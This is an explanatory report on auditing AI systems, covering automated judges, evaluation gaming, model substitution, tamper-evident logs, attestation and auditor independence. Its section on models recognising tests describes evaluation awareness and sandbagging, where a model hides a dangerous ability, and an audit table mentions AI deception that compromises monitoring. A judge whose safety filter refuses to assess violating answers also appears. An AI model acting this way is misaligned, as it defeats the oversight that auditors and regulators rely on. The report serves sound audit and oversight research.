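A pattern search can find an email address, but it can't determine whether a document describes adequate human oversight. For such questions, companies increasingly use an automated judge, like the one that scores Petri's transcripts. The judge's errors are harder to measure than those of a pattern search because human experts don't always agree on the right answer.

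*AIReg-Bench* provides the most direct comparison for the AI Act. It contains 120 fictional extracts, each concerning a single article. Three legal experts and ten language models rated every extract from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). *AIReg-Bench* then measured each model's agreement with the median expert score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 0.863, and was within one point of the experts on all but 7 extracts. The weakest model, o3 mini, scored 0.624.

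o3 mini erred mostly by being too lenient. It scored 54% of the extracts higher than the middle expert did, and fewer than 2% lower. An auditor who used it would approve systems too easily, and a larger sample would not help, because the leniency would be the same in every document. When GPT-4o, another lenient model, was told to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were slightly stricter than the experts on average. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

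A more lasting problem is that the experts disagreed with each other. Their agreement on a related measure was only 0.651, mainly because one was much stricter than the others and another much more lenient. They disagreed most about a credit-scoring system's risk management, which one expert rated 1 and the other two rated 5. The middle rating was 5, so a model that answered 5 would count as right. A high score on *AIReg-Bench* therefore means that a model can predict the middle opinion of three lawyers. This is useful for sorting documents, but a court might decide differently.

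*EADC* (2026), a benchmark of compliance in language models, reports similar results from a smaller comparison. Its judge's scores for 36 responses had a correlation of about 0.82 with human scores. Correlation alone would not reveal a judge that always scored one point too high, but the paper also reports only a small systematic difference between the judge's scores and the human ones. With 36 responses, the comparison could still have missed a problem that affects only one type of requirement.

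Judges can also make one kind of error much more often than the other. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on whether answers respected human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm without examples in its instructions, and about 5 with them. Another judge wrongly flagged acceptable answers more often than it missed violations. One judge's safety filter often made it refuse to assess violating answers, so these were disproportionately missing from its results.

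### The same answer in different words

A judge may also give inconsistent verdicts. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges score a model's answers to about 350 questions. They then translated both the questions and answers into five languages and had the judges score them again. The verdicts should not have changed, because the meaning stayed essentially the same.

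Most judges were fairly consistent about whether answers on violence and similar subjects were safe, but much less consistent for automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.7% of the time, but its agreement after correction for chance was only 0.09. Both figures can be true because it called nearly every answer safe. If a judge marks 2 answers in 100 as unsafe in English and a different 2 in French, the verdicts match for 96 answers, but no answer is marked unsafe in both languages.

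The judges' ratings also differed. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the regulated advice as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while other judges accepted most of it. The study had no human reference scores, so it measures consistency, not accuracy. But a bank that replaced one judge with another could see its compliance rate fall sharply with no change in its system, because the new judge applies a different standard of "safe".

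Deliberate attacks make judging even harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that several safety judges did little better than chance when checked against 6,642 human labels, though its sample contained only outputs that another judge had flagged as harmful.

### A judge that noticed the faults and a gate that ignored them

Even a judge that notices a problem may not affect the result. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's AI agent, which takes food and drink orders. A judge scored the agent's test conversations, and a separate automated gate decided whether each one passed. People then read the full transcripts. In one batch, they identified 9 recurring problems, of which the gate had caught 2. In another batch, of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate had caught.

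The judge had detected much more than this suggests. It wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. But the judge could score only three qualities: understanding the customer's intention, personalisation, and matching the brand's tone of voice. It recorded 113 of the 114 problems under tone of voice. The gate didn't use these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule.

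In one kind of test conversation, a customer fills the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and then asks to confirm the order anyway. To spot the danger, a judge has to compare the allergy message with the earlier order, and it needs a safety category to record the problem.

Rogan and Gladen's formula can't correct the result of a gate that never flags anything, because the observed rate is zero whether 1% or 50% of the conversations are defective. Zhang and colleagues conclude that automated judging can guard against the return of known faults but can't replace human review. Their evidence comes from one company's system, and a better scoring sheet connected to the gate would probably have caught many more defects. But the company learned that the gate was missing defects only because people had read the conversations. A company that relies on an automated judge should therefore have people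 label a random sample of its verdicts, including the passes, and estimate the error rates separately for each requirement.

### Checking the checker after an update

Those error rates apply only to one version of the judge. The company that supplies the underlying model may replace it under the same name, and the new version may be stricter, be more lenient or miss different faults. Auditors therefore have to validate their tools again, just as they re-examine the systems they audit.

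In *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built software that tracks whether the evidence about an auditing tool still applies. They tried it on RepoAudit, an AI agent that searches program code for faults. The software stores the tool's test results with the settings that produced them, including the model, the instructions and the code under examination. When one of these settings changes, the software withdraws the old results and marks the tool "inconclusive" until matching evidence arrives. The company decides in advance whether an inconclusive status blocks a release or allows it with a recorded exception.

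The researchers ran RepoAudit 40 times with each of two OpenAI models. When they switched models, the software withdrew the first model's evidence as intended. When they tightened the policy without changing the evidence, the tool's status fell from "pass with exceptions" to "fail". Updating the status took about a thousandth of a second for one setting and at most 1.62 seconds for 1,000 settings together, within the 5 seconds the researchers had allowed.

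The "inconclusive" status serves the same purpose as an auditor's disclaimer, and ETSI's statuses have no equivalent. But the experiment measured only how quickly the software updates a verdict, not whether RepoAudit finds real faults. If a supplier replaces a model without reporting anything that distinguishes the new version, the software will not detect the change and the old evidence will still appear valid.

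To recheck a tool's accuracy after an update, someone has to run the new version on cases with known answers. The support assistant's owner could reuse its 200 known leaks and 1,000 clean outputs after every scanner update. If the scanner catches 160 of the 200 leaks, its detection rate lies between about 74% and 85%, so this set would reveal a large drop but could miss a small one. The company should also add newly labelled outputs when the assistant changes, because a scanner that recognises names in one model's neat summaries may miss them in another model's looser writing.

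Without this work, an improvement in the scanner can look like an improvement in the assistant. Suppose the assistant's true leak rate stays at 0.125%, while an update lowers the scanner's false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.1% and leaves its detection rate at 80%. The measured leak rate would fall from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the weekly report would show a third fewer leaks. Running both versions of the scanner on the same outputs for a week would reveal the cause.

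## Can the checks be trusted when the audited company runs them?

A company can compare the accuracy of two versions of a scanner by running both on the same outputs, but it also chooses those outputs. Under ETSI's method, the audited company makes most such choices and supplies the evidence, so an outside auditor may see only what the company decided to measure. At a workshop on outside evaluation, Rumman Chowdhury of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence said that in standard AI practice, "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

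A conflict of interest can weaken the checks even when nobody is cheating. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how a safety team with a release date to meet can narrow its tests or approve a model too early. The results can also mislead the auditor if the company leaves out bad ones, tunes its system to tests it already knows, or tests a different system from the one it runs, or if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

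### Leaving out bad results

Suppose the bank from the earlier example receives 8,000 applications a month through its branches and 2,000 through brokers. The difference in approval rates between men and women is 3 percentage points in the branches and 15 through brokers. If men and women use the two channels in the same proportions, the overall difference is 5.4 points, which is over the bank's limit of 5. If the bank limited the audit to branch lending, it would report 3 points and pass without misstating any number.

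*Frontier AI Auditing* calls a similar error "portfolio blindness". An AI company may run dozens of models, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product and versions adapted for individual customers. A good result for the best-known model reveals little about the others.

Repeating a check also lets the company choose which result to report. The support assistant with a true leak rate of 0.6% had about a 45% chance of passing its 0.5% limit on 1,000 outputs. If the company drew five separate samples and sent the auditor only the best one, that chance would rise to about 95%. Automation makes this tempting because an extra run takes almost no effort. The auditor can prevent it by requiring a record of every run, including abandoned ones, but needs some way to detect runs the company didn't record.

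Some employers in New York withheld the results of their bias audits, and nobody knows how often AI companies do the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors pick logs at random, compare public documents with private ones, and give employees a protected way to report omissions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors in other fields do.

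### Practising for the test

In the 1990s, the software company Pendragon accused Sun Microsystems of manipulating CaffeineMark, Pendragon's test of how fast computers run Java programs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the case as a warning about AI benchmarks.

A test can also lose its value without any cheating. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, was once a standard measure of how well models write code. In February 2026, OpenAI said it no longer served this purpose, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores, and many of the tests OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions, which lowers them.

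Continuous auditing increases the risk that engineers will tune the system to the test, because the same test runs every night and they see each failure. Suppose a chatbot withstands 184 of 200 known attacks, or 92%. The engineers block the exact wording of the 16 attacks that succeeded, and the next night's score is 100%. The chatbot would still withstand about 92% of 200 new attacks.

Secret tests make it harder for a company to game the checks. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme that evaluates models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But an outside auditor usually has to send the questions to the company's servers, where the company can store them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements do too little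 to keep evaluators' tests private.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that companies promise not to view, keep or train on the test questions without the auditor's consent. The auditor could also plant canaries in the test, which are distinctive pieces of text that a later model should not know. If the model can complete one, someone has probably trained it on the test, but the auditor finds this out only after the test has stopped being secret.

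Replacing the questions regularly limits how much a company can tune its system to them, but a new score may then differ only because the new questions are harder. An auditor could repeat the same 150 questions every month and add 50 new ones each time. If the score on the repeated questions climbed to 98% over several months while the score on the new ones stayed near 90%, the company would probably have been tuning its system to the repeated questions.

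### Testing one system and running another

Two systems with the same model can behave differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives examples of small changes that matter, such as adding a tool, relaxing a filter, or sending some users' requests to another model at certain times of day. An auditor who tests a copy made before these changes is testing a different system from the one people use.

A test of seven chatbots before the November 2026 American elections led to a dispute of this kind. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 14% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). For Anthropic's Claude, the rate was one in three. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable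 results on the web interface. If so, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Testing only the version that voters use would have avoided the dispute.

A provider may also change the model without telling anyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how a company that sells access to a language model could replace it with, for example, a smaller model or a compressed copy that costs less to run. The provider could make the substitution harder to detect by mixing answers from both models. It could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model, so that the auditor tests one model while customers use another. Auditors therefore need questions that look like ordinary customers' requests.

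*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to detect a mixture from the outside. The auditor collects a batch of answers and calculates each one's surprisal, which is high if the advertised model would have been unlikely to write that text. Honest providers' settings also affect surprisal. A hidden system prompt or a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, tends to shift the whole batch. The method therefore works in two steps:

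1. It finds the temperature that best accounts for the batch as a whole and adjusts the scores accordingly.
2. It counts the answers that are still unusually surprising, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

If a provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, the average may barely change, but some of those answers will stand out after the adjustment. In the trials, the method kept false alarms under control across various honest providers and detected low rates of substitution with few questions. The researchers made the mixtures, so the trials don't show how well the method works against a provider that tries to evade it. A lightly compressed copy of the right model would probably be hard to detect too, because its answers would look normal. The auditor also has to calculate how likely the advertised model was to write each answer, which is much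 easier if that model's weights are public.

### When the model recognises a test

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn in training to detect tests and behave differently during them without anyone intending it.

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the automated auditor's conversations. Newer models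 may well recognise tests more often.

A model that recognises a test may behave better, worse or no differently. Deliberately doing worse on a test is called sandbagging. A model might do this to hide a dangerous ability that would trigger extra safety measures.

An auditor can look for such differences by comparing tests with samples of real use. Suppose the support assistant leaks personal data in 5 of 5,000 test outputs and 30 of 5,000 live ones. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but real customers may ask riskier questions. The auditor could run the live requests again in the test environment. If about 30 outputs contained leaks, the original test questions were probably too easy. If only about 5 did, the test environment must be changing the assistant's behavior, either through different settings or through signs that it is in a test.

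Live samples are useful for finding frequent failures with limited consequences. They are a poor way to learn whether a model would help someone make a weapon, because the auditor would have to wait for someone to try. They also expose customers' conversations, so the auditor needs permission and strict rules for handling them.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A sample of live outputs is useful only if the company cannot edit it undetected. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. The company could recalculate all the later fingerprints, but an auditor who had already saved the latest one would notice the difference.

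The auditor doesn't need to read the whole log. The company can send only the fingerprints and keep the contents private until the auditor asks for particular entries. If the company has altered or deleted 1% of the entries since sending the fingerprints, a request for 300 entries chosen at random from the log has a 95% chance of including at least one that was changed or removed.

The log protects only what the company has written in it. The company could leave out an output or record a false one from the start. To check for missing entries, an auditor could send 30 requests through ordinary customer accounts and then look for them in the log. If the company omitted a random 10% of its traffic, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one request missing. If it omitted only leaks, the auditor would find a gap only if one of the requests caused a leak.

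### Hardware that identifies the model

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that other software on the machine cannot read or change. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and model loaded there and signs it with a key built into the hardware, producing a signed statement called an attestation. An auditor can compare this fingerprint with that of the tested model to check whether the loaded model is the same one.

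The method adds a fairly modest amount of computing time. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which protected image models took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long as unprotected ones. But users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose the model's secrets and allow false attestations.

The same hardware can keep an auditor's questions secret. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems outside normal use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

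An attestation covers only what the company loads into the sealed area. If the bank had put its language model there but kept its lending rules elsewhere, the fingerprint would have stayed the same when the rules changed in May. A company could also run an attested version for the auditor and a different version for its customers. To rule that out, the auditor needs attestations for the machines that serve customers.

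### Proofs that hide the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework that uses such proofs in audits. In their example, a financial institution has to show that a credit-risk score came from its approved model. It doesn't want to reveal the model, which is a trade secret, or the personal data behind it.

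The audit has five steps:

1. The institution translates the model into a circuit, a long series of additions and multiplications. Lookup tables replace operations that don't fit this form.
2. It gives the auditor a fingerprint of the circuit, the model's weights and the tables. If any of them changes, earlier proofs no longer apply.
3. It creates a single fingerprint for the whole list of approved inputs. With this, it can later prove that an input is on the list without revealing the list.
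4. It runs the model on one of those inputs and generates a proof of the calculation.
5. The auditor checks the proof with a verification key from the institution.

In mathematical terms, the institution proves that it knows a secret *w* for which

C(*x*, *w*) = *y*

Here C is the circuit, *x* contains the public values, including the two fingerprints, and *y* is the public result. The secret *w* includes the model's weights. A valid proof shows the auditor that the committed model produced the result from an approved input, without revealing the weights or the applicant's data. Scaramuzza and colleagues also cite a system by Toreini and others that uses such proofs to verify fairness measures.

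The researchers measured the cost on a desktop computer:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one result |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 110 | 0.6 seconds |
| Small neural network for credit data | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds |
| MobileNet-v2, an image model | 3.5 million | 7.8 seconds |

Checking a proof took about 0.15 seconds for the two smaller models. The logistic regression produces a result in 4.7 millionths of a second, and proving that result takes about 130,000 times as long. Even so, a lender could prove the results of 2,000 test applications in about 25 minutes with the small neural network, or in a little over four hours with a model the size of MobileNet-v2.

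In the trial, the researchers tested five versions of MobileNet-v2, with about 0.4 million to 3.5 million parameters. All took nearly the same time because the software had padded their circuits to the same size, so larger models won't necessarily be as fast. The trial doesn't show how long language models, which have billions of parameters, would take.

A company can reduce the overhead by proving only a random sample of results and adding the rest to a tamper-evident log. The auditor would have strong evidence about the sampled results and much weaker evidence about the others. Scaramuzza and colleagues write that proving one result in 1,000 reduced the overhead by a factor of 10,000, but their table shows a reduction of about 400-fold for the logistic regression. Neither number is reliable, because the test stream had only 300 inputs and would often contain no proof. In theory, the reduction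 should be close to 1,000-fold.

The circuit also rounds the model's numbers, which can change a result by up to 0.1%. For a credit score of 700, that is up to 0.7 points, enough to change the decision for an applicant at the pass mark.

A valid proof shows that a model produced a particular result, but not that the company uses the same model for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and suggest closing it with attestation, which can identify the running model, or with signed records of which model the company has loaded.

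Neither method can show that the institution chose the right test. The bank could prove that its model produced a difference of 3 points on 2,000 approved applications, but if all of them came from branches, the test would still leave out the brokers' customers. The bank could also prove that the difference was below a limit that is too high for any court to accept. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore leave it to the auditor to check where the approved inputs came from and whether the proved statement matches what the regulator requires.

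### How much outsiders can see

The people with the most access to an AI system are usually the least independent. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, which includes the model's internals and training process. Trusted outside auditors usually have grey-box access to some of this information, and regulators may have either kind. Independent researchers and users have black-box access, so they can only send inputs and read the outputs. Limited access can weaken internal audits too. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors with restricted access may be able to assess what a policy is meant to achieve, but not whether it works.

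*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access, and the paper interprets AL1 as what the code calls current "best practice", AL2 as "the state of the art" and AL3 as "more innovative". It also considers time, noting that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the longest assessments last more than 20 working days.

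*Frontier AI Auditing* instead ranks audits by how far readers can trust the conclusions about a whole company. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) also differ in how much ongoing evidence they require:

| Level | Access and duration | Ongoing evidence | What could still go undetected | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access and some internal information, for weeks or a few months | Little or none | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
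| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, internal documents and interviews, for several months | Some monitoring, including checks that the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, for several years | Automated monitoring of behaviour, releases and computing use | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
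| AAL-4 | Full access for several independent teams, with surprise inspections | Continuous verification with tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are very uncertain. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The two highest levels were not yet feasible in January 2026, according to the proposal. Full access to one model wouldn't be enough for AAL-3, because the auditor also has to see the company's other models, its decisions and how it uses its computers.

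More frequent reporting doesn't by itself raise the assurance level. If the bank controls the nightly feed and nobody else can check it, the auditor still depends largely on the bank's word, as at AAL-1. Frequent evidence becomes more valuable when an outsider can choose samples, inspect settings and follow up on unexpected results.

Under the proposal, each conclusion would also list the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviewed it. This resembles ETSI's living certificate but would apply to the auditor's own conclusion.

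### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still hesitate to criticise a client who can hire someone else next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that payment must never depend on the result and that lead auditors must hold no shares in the company they audit. People who move between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait before working on audits that involve their former employer. Auditing firms would also avoid depending on any one client for much of their income. In other fields, the warning level is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client, but *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a higher limit may be necessary because there are so few leading AI developers.

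Under the proposal, companies would ideally neither choose nor pay their auditors directly, and at AAL-3 the money would have to come from someone else. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from greater demand for audits, although the proposal would also restrict such organisations considerably.

The industry's own position is more cautious. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims and add expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the developer.

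Auditors also depend on employees who can speak to them freely. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the reason given was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator investigating an incident at the company (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

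Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* adds that the requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and starts in January 2028. The audits are annual, so the law doesn't require a continuous feed. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million threshold.

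California has created a state registry of auditors and a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Unregistered auditors may not offer or conduct AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The registry bill, as summarised by CalMatters before the governor signed it, also barred auditors from seeking a job with the auditee during an audit, and from auditing a company if a financial or other interest would impair their independence. Virginia has so far ordered a study of how to license auditors.

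The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public, a concern similar to the one about audit washing. Under the Illinois law, the developer still hires its own auditor, which is one cause of that concern.

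## Do continuous checks help human auditors?

Even an auditor with full access and no conflict of interest has limited time. Supporters of continuous auditing expect it to find faults earlier, cover more than a person could, and leave auditors more time for judgement. Nobody appears to have published a controlled study comparing continuous with periodic audits of AI systems, so these benefits remain unproven. The evidence comes from interviews with auditors, two small experiments, and accounting and cloud security, where continuous auditing has been used for longer.

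If a fault is equally likely to begin on any day, a yearly audit finds it six months later on average, while a nightly check can find it within a day. But the check has to measure something the fault affects, and somebody has to read the alarm.

### The tools auditors had in 2023

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for auditing them. They also mapped 390 tools, counting guidance documents as well as software. They finished collecting in September 2023, before the current auditing agents and ETSI's specification existed.

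| Purpose | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Measuring performance, including fairness | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data from outside the company | 42 |
| Campaigning for changes after an audit | 13 |
| Giving auditors access to a company's models or data | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

These counts come from the paper's text and are slightly lower than those in its summary table. They add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools have several purposes.

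Auditors had plenty of ways to calculate a fairness metric. Outside auditors made good use of Selenium, a general program for controlling a web browser. It let them imitate users and record what a system showed them without asking the company for data. But only 8% of the tools for standards included code or data, and 75 of them were statements of principle or similar documents. Some auditors also doubted that popular methods for explaining a model's decisions were valid.

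The interviews suggest that auditors spent most of their time on tasks other than calculation. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables are", along with how to join them and which metrics to draw from them. The researchers found no tools made for managing audit data. A continuous system could save time here, because someone prepares the data once and the software reuses that work every night. The saving would be smaller if the data source kept changing. A journalist described web-scraping programs that constantly break and need repair.

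Later work has filled some of the gaps. AuditBox collects records, Petri searches for harms nobody has listed, and new dashboards present results to people who don't write code. Work on what happens after an audit has progressed more slowly. Ojewale and colleagues found no public registry of audit reports, and researchers studying New York's hiring law were still asking for one in 2025.

### What accountants learned

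Accountants have used continuous auditing since at least 1991, when Vasarhelyi and Halper described a working system that monitored billing data at AT&T. In *Continuous auditing*, Alles, Tostes and colleagues (2006) cite a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey that found half of American companies used some form of continuous auditing by 2006. They expected the investment to take time to pay off, because auditors would have to redesign their procedures as well as install software.

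The survey measured how many companies had adopted the method, not how much they gained from it. Some of the demand came from legal requirements. Treasury & Risk's *raising red flags* (2008) reports that ACL, an audit software company that supplied Siemens, grew as companies installed monitoring systems to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law passed after the Enron scandal.

*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018; first published in 2006) describes an earlier pilot at Siemens. The researchers built a separate system for the company's American IT audit department that could read Siemens's business software but not change it. They concluded that people greatly underestimate how much of an auditor's procedure and judgement can be turned into formal rules. This supports ETSI's side of the argument, though a control in business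 software is usually easier to define than fairness or effective human oversight.

The pilot also showed that a company can't automate its existing audit without reorganising it. To save money, the team kept close to Siemens's approved audit programme, but they still had to separate the parts that software could handle from the parts it couldn't.

The researchers also considered it critical to prevent "alarm floods". *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, defines these as alarms so frequent that they become overwhelming, and warns that an overloaded auditor might miss a fraudulent transaction. The Siemens team arranged alarms in a hierarchy and sent them to people according to their roles.

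The lender from the earlier example could do the same. When the credit bureau renamed its field, separate checks on blank fields, credit scores and approval rates might all have raised alarms. A hierarchy would show the auditor one entry with the three alarms beneath it. The alarm about blank fields would also go to a data engineer, who could repair them.

These lessons come mainly from people who promoted the method. Vasarhelyi, who helped to invent it, co-wrote both papers. He also co-wrote *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2018), which describes continuous auditing as a rare case of researchers leading a major change in auditing practice. Their warning about alarms is more convincing because it counts against their own method.

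### Ten thousand checks a week

A hypothetical company runs 10,000 checks a week, and 50 of them involve real violations. Its software detects 90% of the violations, so it flags 45 and misses 5. It also flags some of the other 9,950 checks, because the detectors are imperfect and the tests are repeated. An auditor needs 15 minutes to examine each alarm.

| | 3% false positives | 0.3% false positives |
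|---|---|---|
| Real violations flagged | 45 | 45 |
| False alarms | about 298 | about 30 |
| All alarms | about 343 | about 75 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 13% | 60% |
| Time to examine them all | 86 hours | 19 hours |

At the higher rate, reviewing the alarms would take more than two full-time auditors. Suppose the company has one auditor with 30 hours a week for this work, which is enough to review 120 alarms. If the auditor picks those alarms at random, they will include about 16 of the 50 real violations. The auditor would therefore find about 31% of the violations, even though the check detects 90%.

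If the auditor instead takes the alarms in order of arrival, the backlog grows by about 223 a week. After four weeks, a new alarm waits more than seven weeks for review, so even if the software finds a fault overnight, the company doesn't learn of it for almost two months.

Better detection would hardly help. If the software caught 99% of violations at the same 3% false-positive rate, it would raise about 348 alarms, and the auditor could still examine only 120. A less sensitive check might help more. If a stricter rule for raising alarms cut the false-positive rate to 0.3% but lowered detection to 70%, the auditor would receive about 65 alarms, examine them all in 16 hours and find 35 violations, more than twice as many as before.

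This calculation treats all violations as equally serious. A company might reasonably accept many false alarms from a check for leaked medical records but very few from a check on tone of voice. It should set an acceptable false-alarm rate for each check separately, and count the auditor's hours before adding another check.

Automation can therefore save time overall while changing the work people do. In the Governance-as-Code case, people spent most of the remaining hours reviewing flagged failures.

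### FedRAMP 20x and the reviewers' bottleneck

The American government has been trying something similar in cloud security. Its FedRAMP programme decides which cloud services federal agencies may use. Since 2025 it has been developing a faster route, 20x, in which providers demonstrate their security through measured outcomes (Key Security Indicators) instead of written descriptions. Software checks as much of this evidence as possible.

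FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the first pilot, from April to September 2025, drew 26 complete submissions. Its staff finished reviewing only 13 in that time because they had not expected so much demand. FedRAMP concluded that the indicators could show a service's security in near real time and replace yearly manual assessments. It also concluded that the independent assessors would have to completely change how they work.

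A second pilot, which ended in March 2026, produced more practical lessons. FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews went much faster when providers:

- defined clearly what would make a check fail;
- explained briefly what each piece of evidence was for;
- used consistent machine-readable files;
- showed the assessor's comments beside the automated results.

Reviews also went faster when the assessor had read the code behind the checks. But assessors were unsure how deeply to test, and they can't decide that from automated evidence.

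The full scheme opened in the summer of 2026. According to Will's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (2026), by early November it had produced seven entry-level certificates and one at Class C, which roughly matches the old "moderate" level. The Class C certificate went to the AI search company Perplexity, and nearly 100 other products had started the process. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announces that the new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027 and that the older route closes to new applicants on 11 June.

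The new rules still require periodic audits. From January 2027, providers must include every Key Security Indicator in an annual independent assessment, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). FedRAMP says the assessors' role is shifting from a focus on static documents towards verifying processes and outcomes.

FedRAMP 20x is good evidence that a large public programme can run on automated evidence and that human review can become the bottleneck. The published results don't include how many weaknesses the new route finds, how early it finds them, or how many hours assessors save. The certificates also concern security, so Perplexity's certificate doesn't show whether its answers are accurate.

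### Auditing with and without AI help

Park and colleagues directly tested whether AI help widens coverage, though in single sessions and not in a continuous audit. In February 2026, 71 students, most of whom had never done this kind of work, tried to make a shopping chatbot fail. Each spent 12 minutes working with AI agents and 12 minutes without them, and about half started with the agents. One agent suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report.

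The average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2% when students worked with the agents. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way. However, the students decided whether each attack had succeeded, and in the assisted version an agent had already assessed it. They also rated 43% of the chatbot's answers as high or critical risks when working with the agents, compared with 14% when working alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from students being more willing to call an answer a failure. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved agents.

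The agents widened each student's search more than the group's. The average student tried 3.3 kinds of attack with the agents' help and 2.5 without it, but the group tried every kind either way. A company with a single auditor might gain a lot from such suggestions, while one with dozens of auditors from varied backgrounds might gain much less.

The students also relied heavily on what the agents wrote. The agent that looked for failures flagged 275 of 310 answers, and students chose the same category of failure as the agent in 264 of those. The agent may have been right, so the matches don't prove over-reliance. But students counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful, which suggests that many kept the agent's label even when they didn't think the attack had worked.

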